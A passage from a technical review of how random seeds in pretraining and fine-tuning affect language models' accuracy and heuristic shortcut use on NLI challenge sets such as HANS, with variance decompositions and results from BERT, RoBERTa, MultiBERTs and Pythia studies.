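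The correlations among matched MNLI, mismatched MNLI and SNLI were above 0.95. The correlations between ordinary test sets and challenge sets were low, especially for word overlap and the numerical test. Any two tests on which a model steadily improves will correlate by this measure, so the low correlations show that accuracy on these challenge sets didn't follow the general upward trend.

This undermines the common practice of keeping the snapshot with the highest accuracy on ordinary held-out data. That works for ordinary accuracy, but the chosen snapshot's accuracy on the challenge set could be at a high or a low point. Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing snapshots by challenge-set accuracy, which raised several averages but did not reliably reduce the spread.

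Choosing among finished runs by MNLI accuracy works no better. D'Amour and colleagues compared BERT runs and found a rank correlation of 0.07 between matched MNLI and HANS scores, with an uncertainty interval from −0.14 to 0.27. A researcher who did 20 runs and published the one with the best MNLI score would be picking a HANS score almost at random.

In the separate 2025 study of RoBERTa-large, Zhou and colleagues found that none of their five seeds was consistently best across tasks. They were examining the popular belief that seed 42 gives better results, and they tested only ordinary accuracy.

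Longer training can also change the average. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) used the same BERT-base model and three passes over MNLI as the 100-run experiment, and reports that training for more than ten passes at the same learning rate significantly improved HANS accuracy. So the low scores after three passes are partly due to the short training.

### Thirty runs of RoBERTa

In a master's thesis at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) repeated the 100-run experiment with RoBERTa-base. Each run took about 18 hours, so Diender did 30 and compared them with the published outputs of the 100 BERT-base runs. Both sets used only MNLI for training.

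On matched MNLI, RoBERTa averaged 86% and BERT 84%, with little variation in either. The next table covers ten of the 15 HANS templates on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer. Accuracies are in percent, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Template | BERT-base, mean | RoBERTa-base, mean | RoBERTa-base, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19 (17) | 91 (6) | 67–99 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 (18) | 83 (5) | 67–90 |
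| Relative clause | 33 (14) | 77 (6) | 57–86 |
| Conjunction | 45 (15) | 67 (8) | 53–82 |
| Passive | 1 (1) | 18 (10) | 1–41 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 12 (7) | 50 (7) | 34–67 |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor → The senator saw the actor | 7 (4) | 46 (9) | 31–65 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 41 (12) | 60 (10) | 39–91 |
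| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 17 (8) | 54 (9) | 35–74 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | 6 (4) | 17 (10) | 4–37 |

In the subject-object swap row, RoBERTa beats BERT whichever seeds are compared. RoBERTa's worst run scored 67%, just above the 66% of BERT's best run.

RoBERTa also varied less than BERT on the five lexical-overlap templates, the group on which BERT was most unstable. The standard deviation for the five templates together was 12 points for BERT and at most about 7 for RoBERTa. The RoBERTa limit is the average of the templates' separate standard deviations, which the standard deviation of their average can't exceed.

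Across the 15 heuristic-inconsistent templates, RoBERTa's standard deviation is lower than BERT's on six, higher on six and the same on three, based on rounded figures. A better model can vary more between runs, as RoBERTa does on passives. BERT's runs all scored close to zero there, whereas RoBERTa's ranged from 1% to 41%, so some RoBERTa runs learned part of the rule and others learned almost none of it.

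The RoBERTa runs also agreed less than the BERT runs about individual MNLI examples. Of the examples that at least one of two runs gets wrong, both runs typically fail on about two thirds for BERT and about half for RoBERTa. Diender cautions that the RoBERTa runs did not all use the same graphics processor, which can affect results and may account for some of the disagreement.

*ConjNLI* (2020) is a challenge set about conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and is more varied than the HANS conjunction template. Ten RoBERTa runs trained on MNLI averaged 64.5% on the ConjNLI development set, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points. Diender's runs had a similar average on the HANS template but a standard deviation of 8 points. A hard challenge set can therefore give stable scores across runs if it doesn't repeat one sentence pattern a thousand times.

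### Newer models

*Avey-B* (2026) includes a ten-seed comparison of newer BERT-style encoders. On MNLI, the standard deviation was 0.17 points for BERT-base and 0.13 for RoBERTa-base, compared with 0.37 for ModernBERT-base and 0.40 for NeoBERT. Those last two models processed about 2 trillion word pieces in pretraining, compared with 131 billion for BERT, but their fine-tuning was no more repeatable. ModernBERT-large was stable on MNLI, at 0.18 points, but had a standard deviation of 17.8 points on a reading-comprehension task. The comparison has no challenge sets, so it does not measure how much runs of these models differ in their use of shortcuts.

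Average scores on the older challenge sets have risen. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion weights, using three seeds each. Among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy, the best score on each part of the Stress Test was at least 76.8%. In the 2020 survey, the best averages were 62.3% on negation and 67.5% on word overlap.

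On HANS, the best model reached 98.9% on the lexical-overlap examples, but no model exceeded 71.2% on the constituent examples or 70.3% on the subsequence examples. The same table lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be an error, since the best scores on the three parts average 80%. Gupta and colleagues report these scores as averages over the three seeds, without standard deviations, so the results don't show whether the better models also vary less between runs.

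## Why predictions on challenge sets change together

If a run's answers varied independently of one another, the gains and losses in accuracy would mostly cancel out over thousands of examples. This is close to what happens on MNLI. On HANS and parts of the Stress Test, many answers change together, so the gains and losses don't cancel out.

### Splitting the variance in two

Zhou and colleagues showed this in their 2020 study by splitting the variance of accuracy, which is the square of the standard deviation, into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run labels example i correctly and 0 if it does not. On a test with N examples,

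accuracy = (1/N) · Σ Cᵢ

The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of every term with every term, including itself:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

An example's covariance with itself is just its variance. Taking those N terms out, and noting that every other pair appears twice, gives

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) · Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) · Σ_{i<j} Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The single-example part, on the left, measures how much individual answers vary between runs. If a fraction p of runs gets an example right, that example's variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The formula adds N of these variances and divides by N², so this part can never exceed 0.25/N. On the 30,000 examples of HANS, it can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.29 points.

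The covariance part measures how much answers change together. The number of pairs of examples grows with the square of the test's size, and HANS has about 450 million pairs. This part therefore roughly equals the average covariance between two examples, and a longer test does not shrink it.

The table gives the square root of each part, in percentage points, for ten runs of BERT-base. These are standard deviations rather than variances, so the squares of the two middle columns add up to the square of the total, apart from rounding.

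| Test set | Total | Single-example part | Covariance part | Share of variance from covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 44% |
| SNLI-hard | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 45% |
| EQUATE, natural | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 22% |
| Stress Test, negation | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 93% |
| Stress Test, word overlap | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 96% |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | over 99% |
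| EQUATE, synthetic | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 | 99% |
| Stress Test, numerical | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | 99% |

Individual answers vary no more between runs on HANS than on MNLI. Multiplying the single-example part of the variance by N gives the average variance of one example, which is about 0.030 on HANS and 0.032 on MNLI. But the average covariance between two examples is almost 90 times as large on HANS. It is only about 0.0002, but there are hundreds of millions of pairs.

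Covariance can also be negative. On SNLI, the total standard deviation is 0.11 points, less than the 0.13 that independent answers would produce, so runs that do worse on some examples tend to do better on others. With only ten runs, this could be due to chance.

### Blocks of similar examples

Zhou and colleagues also plotted how strongly the answers to each pair of examples were correlated over the course of training. On MNLI, the correlations were uniformly low. On HANS, which lists its examples template by template, the plot showed sharply bounded blocks of highly correlated examples that matched the templates.

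One reported pair of examples has the highest covariance in HANS. "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails that the author encouraged the lawyer, while "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail that the senators supported the manager. Their covariance of 0.278 is the highest possible over ten runs (when dividing by nine instead of ten). It means that BERT got both examples right in the same five runs and both wrong in the other five. A general tendency to answer "entailment" can't explain this, because it would make a run right on one example and wrong on the other. But among 450 million pairs, some will match perfectly by luck, so the blocks are much better evidence than any single pair.

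### What 1,000 examples of one template are worth

The 100 BERT-base runs averaged 19% accuracy on the 1,000 examples of the subject-object swap template, with a standard deviation of 17 points. If predictions on different examples varied independently between runs, the standard deviation would be at most about 1.2 points. Correlation between the predictions accounts for the difference.

Suppose that all 1,000 examples are equally difficult, so that each has a 19% chance of being right in a given run. If the answers were independent, the standard deviation would be

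√(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000) ≈ 1.2 points

The observed figure is about 14 times as large. If every pair of examples has the same correlation ρ, the variance for n examples is

Var(accuracy) = [p(1 − p) / n] · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Putting in p = 0.19, n = 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.17 gives ρ ≈ 0.19. (That it equals the average accuracy is a coincidence.) This formula also predicts what would happen with a shorter or longer test:

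| Examples from the template | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with ρ = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.4 | 20.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 17.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 17.0 |

More examples from the same template therefore barely reduce the spread. Five independent examples would give a standard deviation of about 17.5 points, so one run's 1,000 answers estimate BERT-base's average accuracy on swaps about as precisely as five independent answers would. They estimate that particular run's accuracy on such sentences much more precisely, to within a point or two.

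Five is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that all examples are equally difficult. If some are harder than others, the average of p(1 − p) is lower than 0.19 × 0.81, so the same observed spread implies a higher correlation. For instance, if every run failed on half of the examples and each of the others had a 38% chance of being answered correctly, the 1,000 examples would be equivalent to about four independent examples.

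Tests of more recent language models have a related problem with correlated answers. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends adjusting error bars when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. If the answers within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation. On the reading-comprehension test DROP, the adjustment tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34, equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions. The same arithmetic applies to the BERT calculation, although that calculation accounts for random variation between training runs rather than in the choice of test questions.

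### Test-set noise and real differences between runs

Two runs can score differently because one is really better at the kind of example in the test, or because they are equally good and happen to differ on these particular examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separates the two possibilities. For a test of n randomly chosen examples, an unbiased estimate of the real variance is

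real variance = [n / (n − 1)] · (variance of test accuracy − single-example part)

The subtraction leaves the covariance part. Apart from the factor n/(n − 1), which is almost 1, Zhou and colleagues' covariance is therefore the same quantity that Jordan counts as real differences between models. On this reading, practically all of BERT-base's 1.51 points of variation on HANS are real, while on MNLI the real standard deviation is 0.16 points, compared with a total of 0.24. "Real" means the difference would persist on new examples of the same kind, which for HANS means new sentences from the same templates.

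Jordan's main experiment trained image classifiers 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. The best and worst fully trained models differed in accuracy by 1.4 points on the 10,000 test images. But the standard deviation was 0.149 points, and errors that were independent from image to image would alone produce 0.145. The estimated standard deviation of the models' true accuracy was only 0.033 points. As a check, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points.

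Jordan then fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, with 3,668 training pairs and 1,725 test pairs. BERT-base had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated real standard deviation of only 0.21. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real variation therefore made up about 7% of the variance for BERT-base and 86% for BERT-large.

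Selecting BERT-base seeds by validation score barely helped. The top 15% of runs were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The real variation in BERT-large came from unstable fine-tuning, which could make test accuracies differ by more than 15 points. This differs from the problem on HANS, where scores vary between runs even though ordinary accuracy is stable.

Jordan tested 1,000 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found more real variation on pictures unlike their training data. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ImageNet's own validation images and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set meant to resemble them. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which all deliberately differ from the training images. Jordan does not know why real variation appears with such shifts.

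These differences were also mostly specific to one test set. Results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, were modestly related (R² = 0.14, so one accounts for 14% of the variance in the other). For every other pair of sets, R² was below 0.01, so a run that was good at recognizing sketches, for example, was no better than average on ObjectNet.

One of Jordan's results does not carry over to BERT on MNLI. For some models, a simple formula predicts how much test-set accuracy varies between runs from the error rate, without repeated runs. The formula requires the runs' votes to match the true frequencies. For example, of the images that 30–40% of runs label "cat", 30–40% must really be cats. If the votes matched in this way, two runs would disagree as often as each is wrong. The 100 BERT-base runs were wrong on about 16% of MNLI examples, but two runs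 disagreed on only about 7%.

### Error bars that leave out the training run

A small error bar on a current language model's score may not include the variation from retraining. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures, across many models, the noise from the choice of questions and the noise from the different answers a model generates to the same question. Both can be small for a given model even if training it again would produce a very different model.

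In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three models trained on mathematics with the same method but different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, a set of ordinary math problems. Generating new answers from one fixed model typically gave an error of only about 0.6 points on the larger test sets. Retraining can therefore change accuracy a lot, but MATH-500 doesn't test for shortcuts, so these scores don't show that the models learned different rules.

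### Do templates create the instability?

HANS repeats each construction 1,000 times, so its large swings might come from how the test was built. Results on EQUATE support this explanation. Covariance accounts for 22% of BERT-base's variance on quantity problems from real-world text and 99% on constructed problems. However, the two sets of problems also differ in content and difficulty, with average accuracy of 60% on the real-world problems and 39% on the constructed ones, so templates may not fully explain the difference.

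But a learned rule should also produce correlated errors. If one run treats complete word overlap as entailment and another does not, their answers will differ on all the sentences where the rule fails. The correlation is then a sign of the difference that the test is meant to detect.

Predictions can change together even when the sentences are not repetitive. The negation and word-overlap parts of the Stress Test use the varied sentences of MNLI and add only a fixed phrase, yet covariance still accounts for 93% and 96% of the variance. Jordan's image sets are not built from templates either, and the runs still differed more on unfamiliar images. In both cases, however, the spread was far smaller than on a single HANS template.

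How much a test score varies between runs depends on what share of the test exposes the shortcut. If the examples that expose it make up a fraction f of the test, and accuracy on them has a standard deviation of s, they contribute about f × s to the standard deviation of the overall score. Accuracy on the lexical-overlap examples in HANS that the heuristic gets wrong has a standard deviation of 12 points, so these examples contribute about 2 points to that of the overall HANS score. With the same standard deviation, such examples would contribute less than 0.01 points on ordinary MNLI test data if they are as rare there as in the training data.

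A good score on one template may also reflect a narrow cue instead of a grasp of grammar. In their HANS study, McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data but left out some of the templates. BERT did well on some of the missing ones, such as sentences beginning with an adverb. But when they left out the passive sentences where entailment is correct, BERT scored 0% on them, probably because it had learned from the remaining passives that a passive premise means non-entailment. Training on HANS-like examples also improved BERT's results on a separate word-overlap test, modestly for long sentences and greatly for short ones, so some of what it learned applied beyond the templates.

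The training code matters too. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned BERT-base with two programs, and both averaged about 84% accuracy on MNLI. On HANS, three runs with a standard program averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 0.78 points, while 16 runs with their own program averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 4. They suggest that different batch sizes may explain the greater variation. The standard program's runs also had less room to vary, because their average was close to the 50% a model gets by always answering "entailment". Both programs' models were tested on the same templates, so the templates alone can't determine how much scores vary between runs.

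### Evidence from naturally written sentences

The best way to test the objection is to look at high-overlap sentences that people wrote. *Looking at the Overlooked*, whose results for BERT across different levels of overlap appear above, also tested RoBERTa-base and compared both models with HANS. One of its SNLI examples has the premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug". Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the premise does not entail it. These are the accuracies on non-entailment examples, in percent, over three seeds:

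| Non-entailment examples | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, all hypothesis words in the premise | 13.3 ± 1.4 | 17.6 ± 0.9 |
| SNLI, at least 80% but not all | 83.0 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.4 |
| HANS | 29.3 ± 4.6 | 48.2 ± 7.8 |

*Looking at the Overlooked* reports that both models did even worse on natural sentences with complete overlap than on HANS, so the low accuracy on HANS is not just a product of its templates. But a single new word in the hypothesis can put an example in the next group, where both models were usually right.

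This explains an apparent conflict with *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022). They found that BERT-base got 12.9% of HANS non-entailment examples right, but 82.5% of the non-entailment examples in the MNLI development set where more than 80% of the hypothesis words were in the premise. For RoBERTa-large, the figures were 56.2% and 93.6%. They warn that HANS may exaggerate the problem because it uses constructions that are rare in MNLI. They may be right, but their MNLI group mixes complete and partial overlap, and its 82.5% is close to the 83.0% that BERT-base scored on SNLI examples with partial overlap.

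Natural examples provide much less support for large differences between runs. On SNLI sentences with complete overlap, the spread was only 1.4 points for BERT-base and 0.9 for RoBERTa-base. The low averages don't explain these small spreads, since the standard deviation could be as high as 34 points with an average of 13.3%. But a sample of three seeds could easily miss unusual runs. SNLI also contains labeling errors, especially in rare groups like this one, and a mislabeled example would make every run look wrong.

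McCoy and colleagues report one natural example of the same kind of shared failure, an MNLI pair that all 100 BERT-base runs got wrong. The premise is that Ca'daan left the horse Whitebelly behind and borrowed another, Gray Cloud, from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the two horses, so it contradicts the premise.

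## Separating the effect of pretraining seeds from fine-tuning seeds

The 100 BERT-base runs all started from the same checkpoint, so the differences between them came from fine-tuning alone. To measure what pretraining adds, researchers use a crossed design. They pretrain the same model several times, changing only the pretraining seed, and then fine-tune each of the resulting checkpoints several times. (Zhong and colleagues extended this design to five model sizes in 2021.)

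### Splitting the variance

A run's accuracy then has three parts:

accuracy = overall average + effect of the checkpoint + luck in fine-tuning

All runs from one checkpoint share the same checkpoint effect, while the luck differs from run to run and averages out to zero within each checkpoint. The variances of the two therefore add up:

total variance = B + W

Pretraining's share of the variance is B / (B + W), where B is the variance between checkpoints and W is the variance among runs from the same checkpoint. For example, if the standard deviation is 6 points between checkpoints and 8 points among runs from the same checkpoint, the total standard deviation is √(6² + 8²) = 10 points and pretraining's share of the variance is 6² / 10² = 36%.

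Estimating B takes some care, because the average of n runs from one checkpoint still includes a little luck, with a variance of W/n. Statisticians often report the ratio

F = n × (variance of the checkpoint averages) / W

which should be close to 1 + nB/W. If the checkpoints are all equally good, F is around 1. Rearranging gives an estimate of pretraining's share:

share ≈ (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

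### Five BERT-large checkpoints

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI with 20 seeds, making 100 runs in all. Accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4% on matched MNLI and from 83.8% to 84.7% on mismatched MNLI. They tested every run on HANS and the Stress Test. This table gives the F statistics they report and the shares calculated from them with the formula above, using n = 20. For Stress Test parts with two versions, the figures are for the matched one.

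| Test set | F | Pretraining's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 1.71 | 3% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 20.18 | 49% |
| HANS, overall | 4.95 | 16% |
| Stress Test, length | 4.83 | 16% |
| Stress Test, word overlap | 9.99 | 31% |
| Stress Test, numerical | 12.02 | 36% |
| Stress Test, antonyms | 15.46 | 42% |
| Stress Test, negation | 19.62 | 48% |
| Stress Test, spelling | 25.11 | 55% |

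(The captions of their tables describe F upside down, as the variance within checkpoints over the variance between them, but the main text has it the right way round.)

The checkpoint therefore accounts for about half of the variance on negation but only about a sixth on HANS, where most of the variation arises during fine-tuning. Five checkpoints are too few to estimate these shares precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 89% for negation and 3% to 67% for HANS.

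The pretraining seed accounts for about half of the variance on mismatched MNLI, but its effect is small because the best and worst of the 100 runs were less than a point apart.

Runs that did well on one shortcut test also didn't necessarily do well on another. Across the 100 runs, the rank correlation between accuracy on the negation and word-overlap parts was 0.4 to 0.5, perhaps because both tests add a phrase to the hypothesis. The correlation of HANS accuracy with accuracy on the word-overlap part was only 0.2, and with the negation part 0.1.

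D'Amour and colleagues used the same five checkpoints to study shortcuts based on gender. In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. They tested whether it rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real percentage of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across 100 runs. By the same formula, pretraining accounts for about 30% of the variance in this correlation.

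In a second task, the model works out which person a pronoun refers to. On this task, pretraining accounts for about 26% of the variance in reliance on the gender shortcut and 71% of the variance in ordinary accuracy. However, accuracy ranges only from 96.0% to 96.5%.

### Twenty-five BERT-base checkpoints

Five checkpoints give only a rough idea of how much checkpoints differ. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 MultiBERTs checkpoints five times on MNLI and several other tasks. They then calculated how often two runs with different fine-tuning seeds gave the same answer, both when the runs shared a checkpoint and when they did not.

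| Test data | Agreement, same checkpoint | Agreement, different checkpoints | Pretraining's share of the variance in single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| HANS, all examples | 92.2% | 88.1% | 34% |
| HANS, heuristic-inconsistent examples | 88.3% | 81.9% | 35% |
| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 91.7% | 90.4% | 14% |
| RTE (small inference task) | 74.3% | 73.0% | 5% |

The last column is calculated from the agreement rates. If a fraction p of runs gives one of two answers to an example, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single answer. On the heuristic-inconsistent HANS examples, runs from different checkpoints disagree 18.1% of the time and runs from the same checkpoint 11.7% of the time, so fine-tuning produces 11.7/18.1, or 65%, of the variance and pretraining adds the other 35%. The same calculation applies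 with three labels.

Sellam and colleagues point out that changing the checkpoint lowers agreement more on HANS than on ordinary test data. Agreement falls by 6.4 points on the heuristic-inconsistent HANS examples and by 3.5 points on MNLI, but disagreement grows by about 55% in both cases. The checkpoint seems to matter more on HANS mainly because runs disagree more there to begin with.

These shares are for single answers. The share for accuracy can differ because answers on HANS tend to change together, so a new checkpoint can shift the whole score. Sellam and colleagues report that accuracy on the heuristic-inconsistent examples varies by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

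Some of those 20 points probably come from chance differences between fine-tuning runs, since each checkpoint had only five. In the 100-run experiment by McCoy and colleagues, the standard deviations for the three heuristic-inconsistent groups were 12, 2 and 4 points. The standard deviation of a run's average across the three groups would be about 4 to 6 points, depending on how strongly the groups' scores are correlated. If the MultiBERTs vary as much during fine-tuning, the best and worst of 25 five-run averages would typically differ by 7 to 11 points even if all the checkpoints were equally good.

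The original BERT checkpoint, which McCoy and colleagues used, may also be somewhat unusual. It scored higher than all 25 MultiBERTs on a question-matching task and lower than all of them on a reading-comprehension task. These differences could be due to chance or to pretraining, since the MultiBERTs were trained for twice as many steps.

Pretraining accounts for most of the variation on another test, which measures gender bias in pronoun resolution. Sellam and colleagues used a score similar to D'Amour and colleagues'. They kept the weights of 25 checkpoints fixed and trained only a small network on top, five times per checkpoint. The bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The checkpoint averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages of random groups of five runs. Even allowing for rounding, these figures imply that pretraining accounts for at least two thirds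 of the variance.

Sellam and colleagues then trained another 25 networks on each of five checkpoints. Four of the checkpoints were more alike than the first runs had suggested, but the fifth still differed, averaging 0.571 against 0.368 for the comparison checkpoint. Their paper also introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method for such comparisons.

*Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) used the MultiBERTs for a different task and found that scores seemed to vary more with the pretraining seed than with the classifier's seed.

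### Initial weights and example order

The variance within a checkpoint has more than one source too. Dodge and colleagues separated two of them by combining every initialization of the classifier with every data order. Besides the 625 runs on RTE described earlier, they did 625 on MRPC, 625 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and 225 on SST (judging whether a sentence is positive or negative), or 2,100 in all. Every run started from the same BERT-large checkpoint. The table gives standard deviations in points, with each task's score multiplied by 100:

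| Task | Training examples | All runs | Runs with the same initial weights | Runs with the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that initial weights and data order contribute about equally to the variation between runs. On the other tasks, as on RTE, fixing only one of them leaves most of the variation. Most of the variation must therefore come from the particular combination of the two, or from other randomness such as dropout. The experiment can't separate these two sources because it has only one run per combination.

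They also argue that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds of each kind differ significantly on every task. This test is too lenient because it compares seeds picked for being the extremes. Even if all 25 seeds were equally good, the best and worst would typically differ with a p-value of about 0.01, and several of the reported p-values are close to that. The convincing cases are the initial weights on MRPC (p = 0.000002) and RTE (p = 0.0003), and the data order on SST (p = 0.00001).

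The comparison across tasks provides better evidence for good initial weights. One initialization ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST. If rankings on the four tasks were unrelated, the chance of any initialization doing this well would be under one in a thousand.

Failed runs inflate the spread on MRPC and CoLA as well as on RTE. Dodge and colleagues used no challenge sets, so they did not test whether initial weights and data order contribute equally to shortcut use. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) later found that how much each matters depends on the dataset and the model, and that both matter less in fine-tuning when there are more classes.

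### A lottery in 278 small models

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (November 2026), Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park used models small enough to pretrain hundreds of times. The models are transformers, like BERT and most later language models, and have six layers. Their main task is synthetic geometry, which is unrelated to language inference.

Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. Each city appeared only as a code like "p_6400", without its coordinates, so a model had to infer the map from the statements. The models' pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band.

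Fine-tuning then taught the models to give the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test examples mixed the two regions, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Accuracy on these mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%, compared with 10% for always giving the most common angle. On new examples of the kind seen in fine-tuning, the median model scored 89%, and models that failed on mixed examples did as well as those that succeeded.

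To compare the two kinds of seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the checkpoints 14 times each, changing only the order of the examples. These are the accuracies on mixed examples, in percent:

| Checkpoint | Lowest run | Median run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 22.8 | 34.7 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 12.9 | 30.8 |
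| 6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 9.8 |

The 89.9% share for the pretraining seed comes from this grid. It is higher than a typical sample would give, because Yang and Park chose the seven checkpoints to cover the whole range from bad to good. When they repeated the experiment with 43 randomly chosen checkpoints and 10 fine-tuning seeds each, the share fell to 73.6%, which is the better estimate for this task. In that experiment, the standard deviation was 3.6 points between checkpoints and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs of the same checkpoint.

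How well a pretraining seed does depends on the combination of its initial weights and data order. Yang and Park took ten pretraining seeds and paired the initial weights of each with the data orders of the other nine. A seed's original score barely predicted how well its weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other weights. The best new pairing scored 36%, although the two seeds it came from had scored 30% and 25%. Each pairing was pretrained only once, so this evidence is only suggestive.

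### Copying what a lucky checkpoint learned

A correlation between checkpoints and results doesn't show what makes some checkpoints better. Yang and Park suspected the cause was the model's representation of the cities, meaning the lists of numbers it computes internally for each one. To test this, they tried to copy the representation from a good checkpoint (the teacher) into a bad one (the recipient).

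They first continued the recipient's pretraining on ordinary training text, with an added penalty

‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

where h₅(x) is the output of the fifth layer for text x. The penalty is smallest when the two models represent the text in the same way. They then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task with the penalty still in place.

Two bad checkpoints that scored 10% and 7% after normal fine-tuning reached 28% and 27% when trained to match a teacher's internal representations. Training them to match the teacher's predictions instead left both at 7%. Pulling a recipient towards its own original representation didn't help either, so the improvement did not come merely from restricting how much fine-tuning could change the model. Yang and Park also copied 274 different teachers into one recipient. The recipient's accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the accuracy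 the teacher itself reached when fine-tuned with a similar penalty.

This is strong evidence that the representation causes much of the difference between checkpoints on this task. It doesn't show which property of the representation matters, and copying works only partly. In a separate version of the experiment, models given the true coordinates of every city scored 90%.

Yang and Park then repeated the copying test on Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary English text. They used the versions with 160 million and 410 million weights, each with ten checkpoints that differ only in pretraining seed. Most of these checkpoints come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). The fine-tuning text said which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. For only 240 of these people, it also included questions about which country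 they lived in. The test asked this question about the other 160, so the model had to combine two facts.

With one fine-tuning run per checkpoint, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller Pythia model and from 30% to 54% for the larger one. Copying the representation from a good checkpoint raised the smaller model's worst checkpoint from 22% to 40%, compared with 26% when the target was its own representation. Copying also raised two weak checkpoints of the larger model from 28% and 37% to about 50%. It worked only in layers near the output. The comparison of all ten checkpoints used a single fine-tuning seed, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the variance in Pythia comes from pretraining.

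Pythia checkpoints that have not been fine-tuned differ in much the same way as BERT runs do on MNLI. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable across runs. The runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy, and the training loss had spiked in both.

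Larger models don't necessarily vary less. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between 1.3-billion-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens, even when only their initial weights differed.

### Why pretraining's share varies so much

The share of variation due to pretraining seeds ranges from about 3% for accuracy on matched MNLI to about 74% for accuracy on the geometry task. Some of this range may arise because the studies used different models and measures, but there are also good reasons to expect the share itself to vary.

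The share is a ratio, so erratic fine-tuning lowers it even when the checkpoints differ a lot. RTE has few training examples, and fine-tuning on it often fails, which may be why its share is so low. The share rises when fine-tuning can change little of the model. In their gender-bias experiment, Sellam and colleagues kept the checkpoint's weights fixed, so the random choices in training affected only a small network on top.

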